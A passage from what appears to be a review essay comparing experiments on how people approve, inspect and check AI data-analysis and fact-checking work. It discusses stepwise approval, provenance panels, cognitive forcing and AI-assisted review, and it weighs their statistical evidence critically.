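Both offices know of ten errors, but the first has nine times as many undetected errors as the second. If the first office doubled its catch rate, it would know of twenty errors and look worse than the second, even though its reviewing had improved. Offices may also keep quiet about the errors they find. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that firms are reluctant to discuss lost skills because their reputations are at stake. To estimate how often errors get through, someone would have to recheck a random sample of finished analyses, including those that nobody had doubted.

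## Experiments with ways of taking part in and checking AI work

Rechecking a random sample would show an office how many errors get through, but it wouldn't stop them. Researchers have tried to stop them by changing how people work with the AI, for example by pausing it at each step or showing the evidence behind each claim. Ideally, people would still know what the AI had done and notice when it went wrong. Their part in the work also has to take less time than doing the calculation themselves, or there is little point in delegating it.

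### Approving each step

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an AI agent that works inside Microsoft Excel. PISTA first lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or a formula, or makes a choice that affects later steps. An ordinary spreadsheet agent carries out the whole request and then summarises what it did. When PISTA pauses, a panel beside the sheet explains the step and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask a question, correct only that step or continue. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them and keeps the old version for comparison.

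Suppose the shop's owner asks PISTA for her average order and it is about to turn the two blanks into zeros. That would change the data, so PISTA should pause and notify her. But if the zeros were already in the file, she would see only a correct formula for averaging ten cells. Showing one formula in place of the hundreds of cells it fills makes the method easier to check but does little to draw attention to odd rows.

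Sabouri and colleagues tested PISTA with 16 people who had used Excel, most of them graduate students. Each person did one task with PISTA and another with a version that had none of these features. The tasks included looking up prices, calculating weighted revenue and removing duplicates. Afterwards, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted the elements in each explanation, such as steps, reasons, formulas and particular columns.

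| | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Share of the task done correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |

The difference in explanations is statistically clear (p = 0.015, meaning a gap this large would be unlikely if the two tools were equally good). The share of the task done correctly was almost the same with both tools. The difference in issues found is small, and Sabouri and colleagues report no statistical test of it. Their count also includes issues the tool pointed out as well as those people noticed, and the share of issues caught can't be calculated because there is no total to compare the count with. The researchers say that participants detected errors they would have missed in a finished result, but this rests mainly on what participants said in interviews. One said that an output "would be zero" if they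 hadn't gone back to look.

Participants' richer explanations are some evidence, though limited, that they understood the method. PISTA had just described each step in words, so participants could score well by repeating what they had read. Nobody tested whether they could spot a faulty formula later or say what was in the data. Only six of the 16 used the feature that shows formulas, while ten used PISTA's explanations of each step, so the formulas may not have contributed much.

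Taking part also made some people less careful. One participant trusted PISTA more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Another wasn't worried about the changes because each step could be verified. Sabouri and colleagues regard this growing trust as a benefit. However, participants completed only about half of each task correctly with either tool, so they had little reason to check less, though some of the remaining work may have been unfinished rather than wrong.

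### Editing the AI's assumptions

An earlier experiment better shows how many errors people miss when they work in steps. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared three tools built on GPT-4 Turbo. The first solved the whole task at once, like an ordinary chatbot. The second went one step at a time, showing its assumptions beside the code for the user to edit. The third began with its assumptions about each relevant column, with summary statistics, and then produced a plan and code, all of which the user could edit.

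The 18 participants all analysed data regularly and knew Python. Each did six tasks, two with each tool. The researchers had altered the tasks so that the AI failed every trial run, and each task had two problems to fix. When ranking Korean dramas by popularity, for example, the AI treated "Unknown" as a genre and overlooked some extreme vote counts.

Participants said when they thought the result was correct, and the experimenter then checked it. They were wrong in 31 of 108 attempts, although they knew they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes.

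| Tool | Times people missed a remaining problem | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task at once | 13 | 9 minutes |
| One step at a time | 8 | 10 minutes |
| Assumptions, then plan, then code | 10 | 11 minutes |

None of these differences is statistically clear, but people said they felt more in control with the two new tools and found it easier to verify the work.

However, the experiment had only 36 attempts with each tool, which is too few to rule out a useful benefit. If the true rates were 13 in 36 and 8 in 36, researchers would need about 160 independent attempts with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

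The tool with column summaries also addressed people's familiarity with the data, which most of the other remedies don't. One participant spotted the "Unknown" genre in the summary and said the tool forced them "to see the data a bit better". Both new tools let people ask side questions without disturbing the main analysis, and 62 of the 82 questions they asked were attempts to understand the data. People therefore seem willing to look at the data when doing so is easy, although Kazemitabaar and colleagues didn't test what they learned. However, people felt more overwhelmed by the information on the screen when using the tool with summaries than with the ordinary chatbot.

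One participant felt less need to validate the result after inspecting every step, much like the person who trusted PISTA. Validating less is risky when each step looks reasonable but the whole analysis answers the wrong question. For example, someone can approve a formula for evening hours, a rule for labelling employees and a test of the model, and still end up with label leakage.

### Showing the evidence behind a claim

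A finished report can make the steps behind it easier to find, even though its reader can't approve them. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyses website visits. When users point at a number in its answer, a panel shows the filters and calculations that produced it.

In one of their examples, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandon their sessions between putting an item in the cart and starting to pay. The panel shows that 67.3% of South African mobile users added an item and 36% went on to the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points. The figure is therefore a share of all these users, but a manager might easily take it for the share of people with something in their cart, which would be 46.5% (31.3 ÷ 67.3). The arithmetic is right, but a reader who can't see the steps could still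 draw the wrong conclusion.

Law and colleagues tested the panels in two online experiments, each with 90 people. A third saw ten statements with no explanation, a third saw them with Python code and its output, and a third saw them with the panel. Participants rated the accuracy of each statement from −3 to +3. All ten statements were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second. Two of the four misreported a correct result, for example by turning "1,844 times higher" into "over 2,000 times higher". The other two came from an analysis that had skipped a filter, so a figure for visitors of all ages appeared as the figure for those aged 45 to 70.

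| What people saw | Correct statements, first experiment | Correct statements, second experiment | Wrong statements, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.44 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel | 2.55 | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The panel had already marked the wrong claims and mismatched figures in red, while people with code had no such marks. The rating of −2.17 therefore shows that people believe a checker that points out an error, not that they find more errors when they can see the steps. The marks were also always right, whereas in practice an automated checker would miss some errors and present those claims as verified. Nobody tested how people respond to that.

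The people who saw code tell us more about detection, because they had to find the errors themselves. They rated the wrong statements well below the correct ones, even though 16 of the 30 were beginners at coding or had never coded, but some may have just compared the statement with the printed output. Their average rating of the wrong statements was still about zero, so as a group they were undecided. People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones, so plausibility did not help them tell the two apart.

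Several comparisons showed no clear difference. The panel was not reliably better than code at persuading people that correct statements were correct. People rated their own understanding of the AI's steps higher with the panel than with code in the first experiment, but not in the second. The panel also had no clear effect in the second experiment on how reliable people thought the chatbot was, compared with no explanation. Law and colleagues note that they measured opinions about accuracy, not whether people made better decisions.

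Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested showing people evidence without marking the errors. Their participants checked facts, not data analyses. An AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence about each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of participants saw different parts of this work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, and its verdicts on these were right about 60% of the time.

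People judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly without help and 73.3% correctly with only the search results and quotations. Calculating from the paper's separate figures for sentences the AI got right and wrong gives about 67% without help, so the gain may be nearer 6 points than 4. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and people did no worse with it than alone on sentences where the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached 86% on the sentences it got right, but they did clearly worse than unaided people on the ones it got wrong.

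This agrees with Gajos and Mamykina's finding that people learned more when the AI left the choice to them, but the evidence for this remedy is still fairly weak. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of assistance, and only this one improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine worked and the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value this low. In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, showing them the evidence made no detectable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

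Practice may also have raised the paper's best result. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave people the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time when people worked unaided and 91.3% when they had the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the people with evidence took part later, and some may have done the task before. The combination with unaided people reached 90.3% in the last round, so practice may account for part of the two-point difference between the groups.

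### Making people think first, or making checks cheaper

People may ignore evidence if an answer is already on the screen. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three methods of preventing this, which they call cognitive forcing methods. In the first, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their choice. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

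The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal would have fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The table shows how often people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

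When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Despite this large improvement, people with cognitive forcing still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. The three methods had similar results, which provide no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

Forcing raised the overall score by only 1 point, although a gain of 19 points on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong would alone have raised it by nearly 5. This suggests that people with forcing did about 5 points worse on the questions that the AI got right (67% against 72%). If so, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The averages are too imprecise to establish that threshold, and forcing could still be worthwhile with a much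 better AI if its errors had very serious consequences.

People were also less keen on the versions that helped them. Those who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An office that chose its software by staff preference could therefore end up with the version that lets more errors through.

Many of Jones and colleagues' students gave up correct answers even after deciding first, and deciding first did not help Gajos and Mamykina's participants learn. Deciding first may work better when the person's own answer can expose the error. An owner who writes down "about 41" before opening the report has a reason to question 32.80, but an analyst who has no idea what to expect can only guess and then abandon the guess.

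Another approach is to make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit, and rely on the AI when checking is not worth the effort. In the experiments, which varied both the effort and the benefit, people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some of these conditions. Explanations may have failed to do so in earlier studies partly because they did not make the AI's answers much easier to check.

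This supports the earlier calculation, in which an easier check is worth doing even when errors are less common. But a maze solution is unusually easy to check, since anyone can trace the path to the exit. If the shop's file doesn't record what its blanks mean, no explanation can make the right way to treat them that easy to check.

### Asking another AI

A reviewer who can't judge a result might ask another AI for help. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions were about facts or logic, and others were about an AI's behaviour, such as whether its message was deceptive.

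Some people worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, each with a short reason. A third group had help from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer among three people and compared it with the model's answer in a separate test.

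On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people answered 36.7% correctly on their own and 20.6% with its help. On the questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with its help. The next table shows these results as counts per 1,000 typical questions.

| Sonnet's own answer | Questions | People right, working alone | People right, with Sonnet's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
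| Wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

Total accuracy hardly changed, but people with help were much less useful as reviewers. If Sonnet answers the questions anyway, a reviewer is useful only on the 347 it gets wrong. People could correct 127 of these alone and 71 with help. The results with Gemini were similar. On the questions Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.2% alone and 21.8% with help. On the others, their accuracy was 11.5 points higher with help.

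Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They recruited the groups in separate studies, with no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The AI's help could also differ from its answer in the separate test. On two sets of questions, the model could search the web in the test but not when it was helping people. The drop in accuracy is therefore not a reliable measure of the harm done by the help, although earlier experiments on over-reliance would predict a drop.

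Offering alternatives did little to prevent the problem. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on the questions about deception, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. They couldn't see the ranking, so the reasons alone must have made the wrong answer more convincing.

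Breaking a question into parts can fail in a similar way. In one example comparing two replies, Gemini had already answered the sub-questions that mattered, and its answers favoured the reply the user had not preferred. The three people with this help all chose that reply, taking 57 to 347 seconds, and working through the parts may have felt thorough to them. The three people working alone all chose the other reply, taking 27 to 80 seconds. Nobody in either group saw the earlier conversation, so the user's preference may not be a fair standard.

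A second AI, rather than a person, could also check the first, which works best if the two make different mistakes. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. Someone who always knew which answer to choose would be right 74.9% of the time with the two models, and 78% to 79% of the time with one model and a group of people. In practice, even the best rules that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between a person's answer and a model's did slightly worse on average than relying on the more accurate of the two.

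These results may underestimate what a second AI could do with a data file, because it could repeat the analysis from the raw data and compare the numbers. That should expose a filter the first AI skipped, unless the second skips it too. However, the software engineer described by Ma and colleagues had agents criticise each other's work, and his notebook still contained label leakage.

### Comparing understanding, catch rate and time

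No experiment measured all three outcomes well, and the tasks are too different for a fair ranking of the remedies.

| Remedy | Understanding | Catching errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing at each step (Sabouri and colleagues) | Fuller explanations of the method | Slightly more issues found, no test reported | Not compared |
| Editable steps and assumptions (Kazemitabaar and colleagues) | Not tested | No clear difference | No clear difference |
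| Panel of steps behind each claim (Law and colleagues) | Higher self-ratings than with no explanation | Tested only with errors marked in red | Not compared |
| Evidence without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | Not tested | Better at first, no clear benefit after practice | Unclear |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Not tested | Better when the AI was wrong, no overall gain | A 30-second wait in one version |
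| Suggested answers from an AI (Shi and colleagues) | Not tested | Worse when the AI was wrong, but observational | Extra time did not reliably help |

PISTA has the best evidence of improving understanding, but it was compared only with an agent that did everything at once. Neither Sabouri and colleagues nor Kazemitabaar and colleagues included a group that worked without AI, so it is unclear whether people who approve each step understand the method as well as people who carry it out themselves. Nobody measured whether any of these remedies made people more familiar with the data.

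Showing people evidence without a verdict seems the most promising way to help them catch errors in data analysis, despite its mixed results. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study nearly always checked something but often didn't know what to test. Asking such people to pause, or to decide first, would give them more chances to check without telling them where to look. A list of missing values and unusual rows would at least show them relevant evidence. The readers in Virk and Liu's study may have benefited in a similar way from seeing the AI's method as separate steps.

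The time a remedy takes also matters, because people could spend it on ordinary checking instead. In the experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, working one step at a time took 45 seconds longer per task on average than using the ordinary chatbot, or 27 minutes longer over 36 attempts. People missed a remaining problem five fewer times. If both differences were real, each extra catch would have taken about five and a half minutes, which is worthwhile if a wrong result could cost thousands of dollars. But both differences could be due to chance, so people might not have caught any more problems by spending the extra 27 minutes.
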